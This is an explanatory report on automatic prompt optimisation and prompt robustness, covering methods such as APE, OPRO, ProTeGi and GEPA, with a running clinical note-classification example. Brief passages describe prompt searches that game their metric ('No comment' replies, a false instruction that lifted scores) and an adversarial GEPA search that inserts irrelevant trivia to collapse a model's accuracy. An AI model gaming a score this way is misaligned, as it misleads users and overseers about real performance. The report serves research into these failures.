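# Automatic prompt engineering and robustness metrics as search objectives

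## What is automatic prompt engineering, and when is a prompt robust?

Automatic prompt engineering, or automatic prompt optimisation, is the use of an algorithm to write the instructions that a large language model follows in a task. The model generates text in response to a prompt and an input. The prompt is the instruction, which stays the same each time the task is repeated. The input, such as a doctor's letter or a customer's email, changes from case to case. The algorithm proposes many prompts, tries them on examples with known answers, and keeps the one that scores best.

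The search changes only the prompt, not the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it responds. Fine-tuning, the main alternative, changes the weights by training the model further. According to *From Instruction to Output* (Zaib and Alhazmi, 2026), a survey of prompting, prompting needs no extra training and adapts quickly to new goals, while fine-tuning gives more consistent outputs but needs more computation and data. A prompt search only has to send text and read the replies, so it can also work on a commercial model whose owner keeps the weights secret.

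### The parts of a prompt search

Suppose a hospital wants a register of its patients with interstitial lung disease, a group of disorders that inflame or scar the lungs. The information sits in free-text clinic notes, and someone has to turn each note into a yes or a no. The hospital might start with this prompt and consider two rephrasings of it:

- Prompt A: "Does this note state that the patient has interstitial lung disease? Answer yes or no."
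- Rephrasing B: "Read the note and decide whether it documents interstitial lung disease. Reply yes or no."
- Rephrasing C: "Going by the note, is interstitial lung disease among this patient's diagnoses? Yes or no only."

The model that reads the notes is the target model. A scoring rule gives one point when the model's answer matches a physician's and zero otherwise, so the average score over many notes is the model's accuracy. Often a second language model, the optimiser model, writes new candidate prompts based on earlier results.

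Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques*, put the goal into a formula. Written out for n examples, each with an input xᵢ and a right answer yᵢ, it is:

p̂ = argmax over p ∈ V of (1/n) · Σᵢ f( M(p ⊕ xᵢ), yᵢ )

V is the set of all prompts allowed in the search, M is the target model, p ⊕ xᵢ is the prompt joined to the input, and f is the scoring rule. The expression to the right of "of" is the objective, the number the search is meant to raise. No program can try every member of V, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸⁰ strings of twenty words. Practical methods therefore propose a few candidates, score them, keep the promising ones and repeat.

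In a real counterpart to the lung-disease task, people searched for a better prompt themselves. Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, began with short questions much like prompt A, which performed poorly. They had ChatGPT draft longer versions with explicit rules. A lung physician then read the wrong answers on notes from ten patients, adjusted the rules and tried again until every answer on those ten was right. This took three to five rounds per question. The final prompt lists seven grounds for answering yes, including certain findings on a CT scan and the use of either of two drugs. An automatic search replaces the physician in that loop with a program, and medical researchers already use such searches. In *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts*, researchers ran an optimiser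 named GEPA on several target models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

The physician's rules also settle a difficulty in the rephrasings above. Suppose a note reports honeycombing, a scan pattern typical of scarred lungs, but names no disease. A careful human reader might say that the note "documents" the disease (rephrasing B) but deny that it is among the "diagnoses" (rephrasing C). If a model answers the two differently, its answers may correctly reflect a difference in meaning. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) therefore studies only unintended sensitivity, where the meaning stays the same and the answer should too. Most measurements of robustness depend on someone's judgement of whether a rewording keeps the meaning.

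### Four things that "robust" can mean

People call a prompt robust when its results hold up under some change. At least four different changes go by that name.

| Kind of change | What differs | Example in the lung-disease task |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | The wording of the prompt | A colleague replaces prompt A with rephrasing B |
| Input perturbation | The wording of the note, though the right answer is the same | "Shortness of breath" becomes "dyspnea" |
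| Repeated runs | Nothing | The model reads the same note under prompt A twice |
| Distribution shift | The source of the notes | A prompt chosen on lung-clinic notes goes to work in the emergency department |

Papers do not always distinguish the prompt from the input. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) uses "prompt" for the clinical text itself. Its examples include the misspelling "diabetees" and "five mg" in place of "5 mg", which this report calls input perturbations.

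A direct test of robustness to rephrasing is to have several people write the instruction for the same task. Ceballos Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues (2024), in *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings*, collected instructions from twelve medical professionals for ten yes/no tasks and six extraction tasks on clinical notes, and ran them on seven models. They scored the yes/no tasks by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The gap between the best and worst instructions for the same task reached 0.6. The models were small and are now old, so the size of that gap is weak evidence about current systems. Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026), in *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, saw only modest differences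 when they varied the length of the rules and definitions given to GPT-5.2, but they tested this on just ten notes.

Two prompts with the same average accuracy can also give different answers. If prompt A and rephrasing B each get 90 of 100 notes right, they may both get the same ten wrong, or each may get a different ten wrong, in which case they disagree about a fifth of the patients. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis that tested four models, Sadrieh (2026) found that one wording is rarely the best or the worst for every example. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from how a particular wording interacted with a particular example.

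Input perturbations matter because nobody controls how patients and doctors write. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote patient descriptions in a more emotional or more hesitant tone, or changed or removed the patient's gender. They then asked five models and a panel of physicians three yes/no questions, such as whether the patient needed to be seen in person. GPT-4o scored 91.7% on the original descriptions, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%, but lost about ten percentage points when the tone was more emotional. MedGemma-27B had the lowest initial accuracy of the five models but never lost more than four points, so ranking the models by accuracy would not have shown that it was steadier than GPT-4o.

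GPT-4o did the rewriting and might have changed the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the comparison on cases where the physicians' majority verdict had stayed the same. On these cases, GPT-4o lost an average of 3.6 points across all the kinds of rewriting, and the two worst models lost 13 and 14. The physicians' results barely changed, but the researchers had chosen the cases for that reason, so this subset tests the models but does not fairly compare them with physicians. Gourabathina and colleagues also acknowledge that an unchanged verdict does not prove that two descriptions are medically equivalent.

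Repeated runs can differ because a language model usually draws each piece of text at random from a set of likely continuations. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is, and at zero the model takes the most likely continuation every time. Chen and colleagues found the temperature fixed at 1.0 on several OpenAI reasoning models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 no longer lets users set it. In *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, Heston and Hwang (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 all 384 combinations of the findings used in a standard points score for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The model had to rate each simulated patient as low, intermediate or high risk. When they ran the same text a second time, between 23% and 27% of the patients changed category.

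The same experiment also tested an input perturbation. One version of the text stated whether each finding was present or absent. Another listed only the findings that were present and added that the rest were absent. Both versions carry the same information, but agreement with the points score averaged 42% with the first and 63% with the second. Agreement differed by only two to four percentage points between two runs of the same version, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gap. Because the points score is a rule of thumb rather than a record of who had a clot, these figures measure consistency with the rule, not diagnostic accuracy.

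Under distribution shift, the patients are different, so there are no paired answers to compare. A robust prompt should instead maintain its accuracy. Hier and colleagues took their notes from one academic health system and excluded any shorter than 600 words. They warn that results may differ at other institutions, in shorter notes or with other record templates. For example, a prompt that handles long specialist letters may not have been tested on the clipped abbreviations of emergency department notes.

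### Success on one does not imply success on another

Each of the four can fail while another holds. Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues removed randomness from their yes/no tasks by reading each answer off the model's internal scores for the possible labels instead of sampling it. A second run would have given the same result, but the wide gaps between instructions still appeared. Gourabathina and colleagues took the majority answer from three runs for every description, which smooths out much of the variation between runs, but the answers still changed with the patient's tone.

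Robustness to rephrasing may likewise not extend beyond the data used to achieve it. Sadrieh examined training methods that reward a model for treating different wordings alike and found that their gains did not carry over from the training distribution to the test distribution. This result is only suggestive for prompt search, because those methods change the model's weights and prompt search does not.

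Even for one model, stability depends on the question. Heston and Hwang asked Claude Opus 4.8 for risk ratings and also asked how many points each finding deserved. The model gave the published point values in all ten runs, and in all ten runs of a reworded version that listed the findings in another order. Testing only that question would have suggested that the model was stable under rephrasing and repetition, but its risk ratings changed for about one in four patient profiles. A claim that a prompt is robust is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the model, the task and the kind of change.

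### Training, validation and test sets

A prompt search divides its labelled examples into up to three groups. The optimiser learns from the training set, for instance by looking at the target model's mistakes and proposing a rule to prevent them. It then uses the validation set to choose between the resulting candidate prompts. The test set is used only after the choice is final, to measure the chosen prompt. *Evidence-domain translation in the Lyme disease controversy over persistent post-treatment symptoms* used GEPA to refine instructions for classifying biomedical records, with 54 records for training, 18 for validation and 19 held out for testing. Many studies merge the training and validation sets into a single development set and keep a separate test set.

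The validation score of the winning prompt is too high on average, even without any mistakes in the search. If five candidate prompts each have a true accuracy of 90%, the probability that a given one classifies ten out of ten notes correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the five scores 100% is about 88%. The search will then select a prompt with a score of 100%, although its true accuracy is 90%. In practice, candidates are similar and tend to fail on the same notes, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. Each candidate's score is its true accuracy plus some luck, so choosing the highest score also selects for good luck, and the apparent gain from that luck is called selection noise.

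Testing the chosen prompt on fresh examples removes the bias, because those examples played no part in the choice. After getting a perfect result on ten patients, Chen and colleagues measured the finished prompts on notes from 100 others and did not present the first result as a finding. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* (Saha and Edgcomb, 2026), a tutorial on notes from mental health care, recommends freezing the prompt before the final evaluation and never revising it against the evaluation notes. Someone who edits the prompt after seeing the test result and then tests again is using the test set as a second validation set.

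An ordinary test set does not reveal distribution shift, since it usually comes from the same source as the examples used in the search. All 91 Lyme disease records, for example, were cases on which earlier labels agreed exactly, so clear-cut examples were probably over-represented in every part of the split, including the held-out part. Saha and Edgcomb tried to build some shift into their evaluation by having one language model write the synthetic notes for developing the prompt and a model from a different company write the notes for the final test.

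### Who meets the problem

Teams that edit one another's prompts rephrase them routinely. Once a colleague tidies a sentence or adds a rule for an unusual case, the validation score on file describes a prompt the team no longer uses. Experience doesn't guarantee that the new wording will work well. Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues found that only about half of the professionals beat the median instruction with any consistency, and that some newcomers to language models wrote better instructions than experienced users did.

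When a vendor updates a model, the weights change while the prompt and the notes stay the same. None of the four meanings above covers this change, and it can happen without notice. Chen and colleagues used general names such as "gpt-4o" to reach OpenAI's models through their hospital's gateway, and the replies did not show which version had produced them. Their study also suggests that a prompt's accuracy depends on the model. They refined their prompts on GPT-4o and then gave them unchanged to twelve models. Seven were about as accurate as the physicians, and five did significantly worse, though some of those five may simply be weaker models.

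A prompt that isn't robust affects people who supply the inputs but never see the prompt. A patient who writes anxiously, or a doctor who writes "dyspnea" instead of "shortness of breath", has no way of knowing that the phrasing might affect the answer.

The usual objective, accuracy on a validation set, does not measure stability. Two prompts with the same accuracy count as equally good, even if a small edit to one of them would change many of the model's answers. Researchers have therefore begun to include measures of stability in the objective. The central question is whether such a search finds prompts that stay stable under rephrasings it never tried, and whether a model given such a prompt behaves reliably in use.

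## How do prompt optimisers find a better prompt?

Most prompt optimisers propose candidate prompts, score them, keep the promising ones and repeat. When the budget runs out or the scores stop rising, the search returns the candidate with the highest average score on the validation set.

This objective is the same as the earlier formula, except that the search compares only the prompts in C, the set of perhaps fifty candidates it proposes, rather than every prompt in V. A search can't return a prompt outside C, and the methods differ mainly in how they produce these candidates.

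*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also includes a budget in its definition of the problem, allowing the search at most B rollouts. A rollout runs the target model, or a larger system built around it, on one example and scores the output. Model providers charge for input and output text, so rollouts are the main expense of a search.

### One round, with the calls counted

Suppose the hospital has 50 validation notes and a separate set of training notes. Prompt A from the earlier example gets 39 of the 50 validation notes right. The optimiser runs prompt A on ten training notes and finds three wrong answers. Two of those notes report honeycombing on a scan without naming the disease, and the physician labelled both yes. The third mentions the disease, but it is the patient's mother who has it. The optimiser model receives the three mistakes, describes what went wrong and writes three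 new candidate prompts.

| Prompt | Wording | Correct out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Does this note state that the patient has interstitial lung disease? Answer yes or no. | 39 (78%) |
| D | Does this note state that the patient has interstitial lung disease? Count honeycombing on a scan as a yes. Answer yes or no. | 43 (86%) |
| E | Does this note state that the patient, not a relative, has interstitial lung disease? Answer yes or no. | 40 (80%) |
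| F | Answer yes if the note names interstitial lung disease in the patient or reports honeycombing. Ignore relatives' illnesses. Otherwise answer no. | 45 (90%) |

Candidate F wins and becomes the starting point for the next round. First scoring prompt A took 50 calls to the target model. The round then took 10 calls on the training notes, 2 calls to the optimiser model (one for the diagnosis and one for the rewriting) and 150 calls to score three candidates on 50 notes each. The total was 212 calls.

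A search with n validation examples and R rounds, each using b training examples, u optimiser calls and k new candidates, takes n + R · (b + u + k·n) calls. Ten rounds of this search would take 1,670 calls, including 1,550 for validation. Agrawal and colleagues likewise report that GEPA spends most of its rollouts on validation. A smaller validation set would save money but make selection noisier. Even with the current set, F beat D by only two notes, a margin that luck could easily produce.

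### Guessing the instruction, or learning from past scores

Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) uses a model to infer an instruction from examples. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) gave a model five pairs of inputs and outputs and asked for the instruction that connected them. For the hospital, the model would receive five notes with the physician's answers and try to state the rule behind them. APE repeats the request to collect different guesses, 50 by default. It can score all the guesses on a small subset of the examples, drop the weak ones and test the rest on more examples, so that fewer model calls are spent on weak candidates.

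APE also has an optional second stage, in which the model writes variations on the best candidates while keeping their meaning. This improved the average quality of the pool but barely raised the best score, and quality levelled off after three rounds, so Zhou and colleagues left the stage off by default. Accuracy on test examples did keep rising as the number of initial candidates increased from 4 to 128, though by smaller and smaller amounts.

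APE's first guesses do not build on one another. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO), which gives the optimiser model a record of the 20 best prompts so far with their scores, ordered from worst to best, along with three examples of the task. The optimiser model is asked to write a prompt that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible. Each step repeats this request eight times and adds the new prompts and their scores to the record. The record contains no explanation of why a prompt failed, so the optimiser model has to infer from the scores alone which features help.

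Yang and colleagues tested OPRO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Google's PaLM 2-L as the target model. The search began with "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5% on the training examples. "Let's do the math!" reached 78.2% at step 6, and a prompt beginning "Take a deep breath" reached 80.2% at step 107. Each step scored eight prompts on about 260 problems, which takes about 2,100 calls. The search had therefore used roughly 13,000 calls by step 6, and roughly 220,000 by the time it gained another two percentage points at step 107.

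These scores are now of historical interest because APE's main results used InstructGPT and OPRO's used PaLM 2, and later models follow instructions much better. Newer optimisers still use both ways of proposing candidate prompts.

### Criticising the errors

The optimiser model can do more if it sees the mistakes as well as the score. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, built a method called ProTeGi around this idea. One step works as follows:

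1. Run the current prompt on a batch of training examples and collect the errors in groups of four.
2. For each group, ask a model for four reasons why the prompt could have caused those errors.
3. For each reason, ask the model to edit the prompt to fix the problem.
4. Ask for two rephrasings of each edited prompt.
5. Pick eight of the resulting prompts at random, score them, and carry the best four overall into the next step.

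For instance, if a prompt leads to eight errors, there are two groups, eight reasons, eight edits and sixteen rephrasings. The edits and rephrasings give 24 new prompts, of which eight are scored. If four prompts are kept after a step, each produces eight successors, so the next step has 32 to compare. Keeping several candidates at each step is called beam search.

Scoring all 32 on every example would be expensive. ProTeGi treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. In one version, the next prompt to test is the one with the highest value of:

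Q(p) + c · √( log t / N(p) )

Q(p) is the prompt's estimated score so far, N(p) is the number of examples it has run on, t counts the testing steps and c sets the weight of the second term. That term is large for prompts with few tests, so the search tests promising new prompts further before dropping them. On a task of detecting attempts to break a chatbot's rules, this method reached a final score of 0.85 out of 1, against 0.77 when the same number of tests was spread evenly.

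Criticism of a few errors can also make a prompt worse, even when it sounds reasonable. In one case from that task, the prompt missed a message that asked about child-grooming techniques under the pretext of a school project. The model criticised the prompt for focusing too narrowly on attempts to break the rules. The edited prompt then asked whether messages were related to child grooming, which is a different task. Because of this risk, ProTeGi has to score each edit it might keep.

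Pryzant and colleagues call the criticisms "gradients" by analogy with neural network training, where a gradient measures how a small change to each weight would change the error, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. TextGrad, a later software package, extends the analogy to systems with several linked steps. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes TextGrad's sequence of requests. A model first explains how the answer should change to get a better evaluation, then explains how the prompt should change to produce that answer, and finally rewrites the prompt. TextGrad links these steps by passing one explanation into the next request, whereas the chain rule in calculus multiplies the effects of successive steps.

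### Combining prompts, and adding worked examples

EvoPrompt is modelled on biological evolution. It keeps a population of prompts and uses a language model to create new ones by mutation, which changes one prompt, and crossover, which combines parts of two. In the hospital task, crossover might take the honeycombing rule from D and the rule about relatives from E and produce a prompt like F. Low-scoring prompts are dropped, and the rest become parents of the next generation. A useful rule can therefore spread through the population even if the prompt it first appeared in had other faults.

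DSPy is a framework for systems that call a language model in several stages, each with its own prompt. The hospital might use one stage to pull out the sentences about the lungs and another to answer yes or no. DSPy's optimiser MIPROv2 searches over the instructions and the demonstrations, which are worked examples placed inside the prompt. The two interact, since an instruction that is vague by itself may be clear next to three good examples.

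Searching over both instructions and demonstrations creates many combinations. With ten possible instructions and ten possible sets of demonstrations for each of two stages, there are 100 options per stage and 10,000 for the whole system. MIPROv2 uses Bayesian search, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far to choose the next combination to try. Demonstrations also lengthen the prompt, and the user pays for the extra text on every later input.

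### GEPA: reading the traces and keeping the specialists

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) combines criticism with an evolving pool of candidate prompts. It differs from ProTeGi in the evidence it gives the optimiser model and in how it chooses which prompt to improve next.

The evidence is the execution trace, the full text that a system produces while working out its answer. A trace can include the model's reasoning, its searches and the documents it retrieved. GEPA adds any text that the scoring program produces. If the task is to write code, for example, the compiler's error message gives the optimiser model much more information than a score of zero would. Agrawal and colleagues use the term "reflection" for the step that turns this material into a new prompt.

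To choose which prompt to improve, GEPA looks at individual examples instead of the average. Suppose three of the hospital's prompts give these results on four validation notes, where 1 means a correct answer:

| Prompt | Note 1: names the disease | Note 2: honeycombing only | Note 3: honeycombing only | Note 4: mother's disease | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
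| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

A greedy search would always build on D, which has the best average. GEPA first keeps every prompt that has the top score on at least one note. Here, all three prompts qualify. It then removes any prompt that another one dominates, which means the other scores at least as well on every note and better on some. This removes A, which D dominates. D has the top score on three notes and E on two, so GEPA picks D with probability 3/5 and E with probability 2/5. E stays available because it is the only prompt that handles the mother's disease correctly. The set of prompts that no other prompt dominates is called the Pareto front, and GEPA is partly named after it.

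GEPA runs the chosen prompt on a small batch of training examples, and the optimiser model uses the traces to rewrite the prompt. If the new version does better on the same batch, GEPA scores it on the full validation set and adds it to the pool. In a system with several stages, GEPA rewrites one stage's prompt at a time. At the end, it no longer emphasises individual examples and returns the prompt with the highest average score.

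Agrawal and colleagues compared the methods on six benchmarks, which included mathematics and questions that require several searches. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the target model, the starting prompts averaged 53.0. MIPROv2 raised this to 58.7, TextGrad to 59.1 and GEPA to 65.2. An optional crossover step, which combines the prompts for different stages from two lines of descent, raised GEPA's average further to 66.4. On the smaller Qwen3 8B, the same step lowered GEPA's average from 54.9 to 52.4. The researchers used the same settings for both models and suspect that the timing of the crossover was wrong for Qwen.

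### What produces the gains?

These methods change several things at once, so it is hard to tell from a higher score which part was responsible. Agrawal and colleagues tested one part by keeping the reflection step and varying only the rule for choosing which prompt to improve next. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, the starting prompts averaged 48.8. Always building on the best prompt raised the average to 54.9, beam search to 54.0 and GEPA's own rule to 61.3. About half of GEPA's gain in this test therefore depended on its rule for choosing prompts.

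Melcer and colleagues tested whether textual gradients behave like numerical gradients. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on graduate-level science questions, arithmetic with invented operators, and puzzles about who is lying. In some runs they gave the optimiser false answers to learn from. A numerical gradient computed from false answers would push a model towards those answers, but the final prompts' scores did not drop significantly on any of the three datasets. Removing the answers altogether lowered scores on the liar puzzles, but only when the optimiser adopted each new prompt without checking it.

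Their explanation is that optimised prompts mostly contain general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping the answer short enough to fit a length limit. An optimiser can work out such advice from seeing the task, whether or not the answers are right. Part of the experiment supports this. When Melcer and colleagues asked a model to improve the prompt without giving it any data, accuracy rose on the science questions and the arithmetic. Asking it only to rephrase the prompt produced no significant gain on any dataset. A result from Agrawal and colleagues also supports the explanation. Prompts that GEPA had developed on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by nine points when reused unchanged. If the gains had come mainly from how one model responds to particular wording, they probably would not have carried over so well to a model from another company.

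General advice in a prompt can raise accuracy even when it is false. One of the best prompts for the liar puzzles stated that the puzzles always have definite answers and told the model never to accept "unknown". That answer is correct in rare cases, but the target model gave it far too often, so the false instruction improved the score. Melcer and colleagues traced the instruction to a model acting as critic, which had confidently supplied a definite answer to a puzzle that had none. Because the search selected prompts for accuracy, it kept the instruction, which worked on most of the puzzles.

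The same study examined why it helps to check new prompts on a validation set. The check might block edits that make the prompt worse, or it might let the search pick the best of several attempts. To separate these explanations, the researchers reran a setting on the liar puzzles where validation had helped a lot. In 40 runs, the optimiser always adopted the new prompt. In others, it wrote between one and five variants and adopted the best one only if it beat the current prompt. There were 15 runs for each number of variants.

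Choosing among five variants beat the unchecked version (p = 0.0014). Checking a single variant, which can only block a bad edit, had no significant benefit (p = 0.44). Accuracy also tended to rise with the number of variants, though the correlation was weak. The benefit in this setting therefore seems to come mostly from having more attempts to choose from. The evidence covers one puzzle task and one model, and 15 runs could easily miss a small benefit from blocking bad edits. Validation made no detectable difference in most of the study's other comparisons, but each had only five validated runs, so a real difference would probably have gone undetected.

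If much of the improvement comes from making extra attempts, a very simple search should perform nearly as well as a sophisticated one. Chen (2026) tested this in *Simplicity Goes Far* with a control, a stripped-down version of APE. It shows a model randomly chosen examples, asks for a prompt, scores that prompt on a validation subset and keeps it if it is the best so far. It never analyses an error or rewrites an earlier prompt. Each attempt uses one rollout to write the prompt and one for each validation example, so 20 attempts with 50 validation examples use 20 × 51 = 1,020 rollouts.

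Chen first compared StablePrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to train the optimiser model to write better candidates, with a control that switched that training off and left the rest of the system in place. The two versions scored about the same on two sets of classification tasks (76.7 with training against 77.1 without, and 57.6 against 57.2). Training helped on tasks with open-ended answers (63.0 against 60.7) and on a broad test of knowledge (55.9 against 54.1). The control cost about a third as much to run, mainly because it fitted on a cheaper graphics processor, but it took slightly longer on most of the tasks.

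The second comparison set the control against GEPA on the six benchmarks from the GEPA paper, again with GPT-4.1 Mini.

| Benchmark | GEPA score | Control score | GEPA rollouts | Control rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 65.0 | 59.0 | 6,871 | 1,020 |
| HoVer (checking claims against several documents) | 49.7 | 54.7 | 7,051 | 7,068 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 49.8 | 51.5 | 3,593 | 620 |
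| PUPA (getting outside help without revealing private details) | 90.1 | 94.1 | 2,426 | 920 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 48.0 | 48.0 | 1,839 | 320 |
| LiveBench-Math | 64.2 | 59.5 | 1,839 | 620 |
| Average | 61.1 | 61.1 | 3,936 | 1,761 |

The two methods had equal averages, but each did better on some tasks. The control was ahead at following instructions and protecting privacy, where a short statement of the rules may be enough. On PUPA, its winning prompts were 270 tokens (words or parts of words) long, against 1,180 for GEPA's, which had accumulated special cases that did not carry over to the test examples. GEPA was ahead on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math. With six times as many rollouts, the control's HotpotQA score rose to 63.7, still slightly behind GEPA's. GEPA may have kept its lead because a trace can show which stage of a multi-stage task failed, but Chen did not test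 this separately.

The tie also depends on which HoVer run is counted. The control's first run there used only 620 rollouts and scored 45.7, so Chen replaced it with a run as long as GEPA's. With the original score, the control's average would have been 59.6. Each figure comes from a single run, so a difference of one or two points could change if the runs were repeated. The results support Chen's recommendation that anyone proposing a new optimiser should compare it with this kind of control, but they don't establish that GEPA's extra components are useless.

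*Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* goes further by removing scoring from the search. Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) first ran a target model, GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning off, on 35 to 50 tasks per benchmark and saved the traces. They then gave all the traces to a coding agent, a language model that can run programs and edit files. Its only instruction was to study the traces and write a file of rules for future attempts. They used that file as the new prompt, without a validation set or further runs of the target model.

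The agent used programs to count the target model's actions across the whole collection of traces. In one set of customer-service traces, it found that the model had looked up the same kind of record 284 times and that 123 of those calls were exact duplicates. In another set, the model had invented a customer's identifying details in 16 of 50 telephone-support cases. The agent also found that the model had never taken a payment, even though some faults could not be fixed until the customer paid an overdue bill. An optimiser that reads only a few traces at a time is likely to overlook that omission, because no single trace makes it obvious.

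When every method could use only the same collection of tasks, the coding agent's prompts raised accuracy by an average of 16.6 points across four benchmarks. GEPA gained 10.9 points and SkillOpt, another search method, gained 5.3. The agent scored highest on household tasks, telephone support and, by less than a point, retail customer service. GEPA did best on spreadsheets, with 60.7% against 51.3%. Each of the coding agent's prompts cost about $1.60 to produce, not counting the original runs.

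But the comparison put GEPA at a disadvantage. Singh and colleagues limited it to 120 scored runs per benchmark, while Agrawal and colleagues had used between 1,839 and 7,051. Scoring one prompt on the entire collection takes 35 to 50 runs, so GEPA could fully evaluate only two or three prompts. Doubling the limit on the telephone-support benchmark did not change GEPA's final prompt, but Singh and colleagues did not report this check for the other three benchmarks. The test sets also contained only 40 to 50 tasks, so each run's score has a standard error of about seven points.

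Singh and colleagues also gave GEPA and SkillOpt a separate validation set. They claim in the abstract that the coding agent stayed ahead on two of the four benchmarks, but in the detailed results it leads only on the household tasks. The GEPA and SkillOpt scores on those tasks are repeated from the earlier comparison because neither was rerun. GEPA scored highest on retail and spreadsheets, and SkillOpt on telephone support. The study shows that a capable model with broad evidence can write a good prompt in one pass, but not that search has become unnecessary.

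This may be consistent with the finding that more attempts help, because a better-informed first attempt could leave less for selection to add. Melcer and colleagues found that their searches levelled off quickly, whereas OPRO had kept improving for over a hundred steps. They suggest that newer models write a fairly complete prompt straight away. When a search chooses among several decent candidates, the result depends heavily on the score it uses to choose.

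### Rephrasing has no place in the objective

A search can satisfy its objective in ways its designer did not intend. When Zhou and colleagues used APE to find prompts that made answers more truthful, some of the winning prompts led the model to reply "No comment". That reply contains nothing false, so a measure of truthfulness alone does not penalise it for being useless. Accuracy has a similar gap because it measures only how one exact wording performs.

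Yang and colleagues found that prompts with similar wording can produce very different scores. On the GSM8K test set, PaLM 2-L scored 71.8% with "Let's think step by step." and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together.", but 49.4% with a sentence that combined the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." The model ran at temperature zero, so random sampling does not explain the differences. PaLM 2-L is an old model, and this version was not trained to follow instructions, which may have made it unusually sensitive to wording.

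A newer model can also fail after an apparently harmless edit. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's objective so that it searched for additions that lowered the score without contradicting the task. GEPA inserted trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins around the original instructions. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the answer placeholder instead of filling it in. Adding irrelevant sentences is a larger change than rephrasing, and GEPA was searching for additions that did damage. Still, nobody could have predicted the drop from the original prompt's score alone.

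Some optimisers already produce the information needed to detect a fragile prompt. ProTeGi and the optional stage of APE both rephrase strong candidates and score the results. But the standard objective has no term for rephrasing, and each rephrasing competes as a separate candidate, so a low score eliminates the rephrasing without changing the original's score.

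## How much of the gain survives on new examples?

The gain shrinks on new examples for two reasons. Selection noise inflates the winning prompt's validation score, and even a real improvement may hold only for examples like those used in the search.

### Estimating selection noise

Suppose a search compares k candidates with the starting prompt on n validation examples, and none of the candidates is truly better. For each example, subtract the starting prompt's score from the candidate's. Let s be the standard deviation of these differences, which measures how much they vary from one example to the next. The candidate's average gain then varies by chance with a standard error of s/√n, and the largest of the k gains will be roughly:

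apparent gain ≈ s · √( 2 ln k / n )

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to a GEPA search that scored nine candidates on 100 questions, with s = 0.181. The standard error is 0.181/√100 = 0.0181, or 1.8 points. Since √(2 ln 9) is about 2.1, the best-scoring of nine candidates with no real gain would appear to gain about 3.8 points by luck.

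The estimate tends to be too high because it treats the candidates as independent, which they rarely are. It also uses √(2 ln k), which is an upper limit on the average maximum of k standard normal draws. For nine draws the true average is about 1.5, and using it lowers the estimate to 2.7 points. Giummarra and colleagues checked the formula by simulation. They shifted the real differences to average zero, flipped their signs at random, kept the best of nine results and repeated this 20,000 times. The median gain was 2.6 points, and one run in twenty exceeded 4.6.

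In the hospital example, candidate F got 45 of 50 notes right and prompt A got 39. Suppose F fixed seven of A's errors and broke one correct answer. Then s is 0.38, and with three candidates the formula gives 8 points, less than F's gain of 12. But if the search had tried 30 candidates over ten rounds to find the same gain, the formula would give 14 points, so F's lead could be luck. Using 200 validation notes instead of 50 would halve both estimates but require four times as much scoring.

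### Equal validation gains, unequal test gains

Giummarra and colleagues ran GEPA and SkillOpt on two target models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. SkillOpt edits a file of written advice that accompanies the prompt, and accepts an edit only if it raises the score on a validation set. Claude Opus 4.8 was the optimiser model, and every search began with a one-line prompt. The test sets contained 500 HotpotQA questions and 250 competition problems from a collection called MATH-500. These are the results with DeepSeek, in points:

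| Search | Candidates scored | Validation examples | Noise estimate | Validation gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA on HotpotQA | 9 | 100 | 3.8 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| GEPA on MATH-500 | 3 | 100 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| SkillOpt on HotpotQA | 20 | 100 | 7.9 | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt on MATH-500 | 20 | 50 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 0.4 |

The GEPA figures use a score that combines correctness with formatting and completed replies. The SkillOpt figures for HotpotQA are F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the right answer, and those for MATH-500 are percentages of correct answers.

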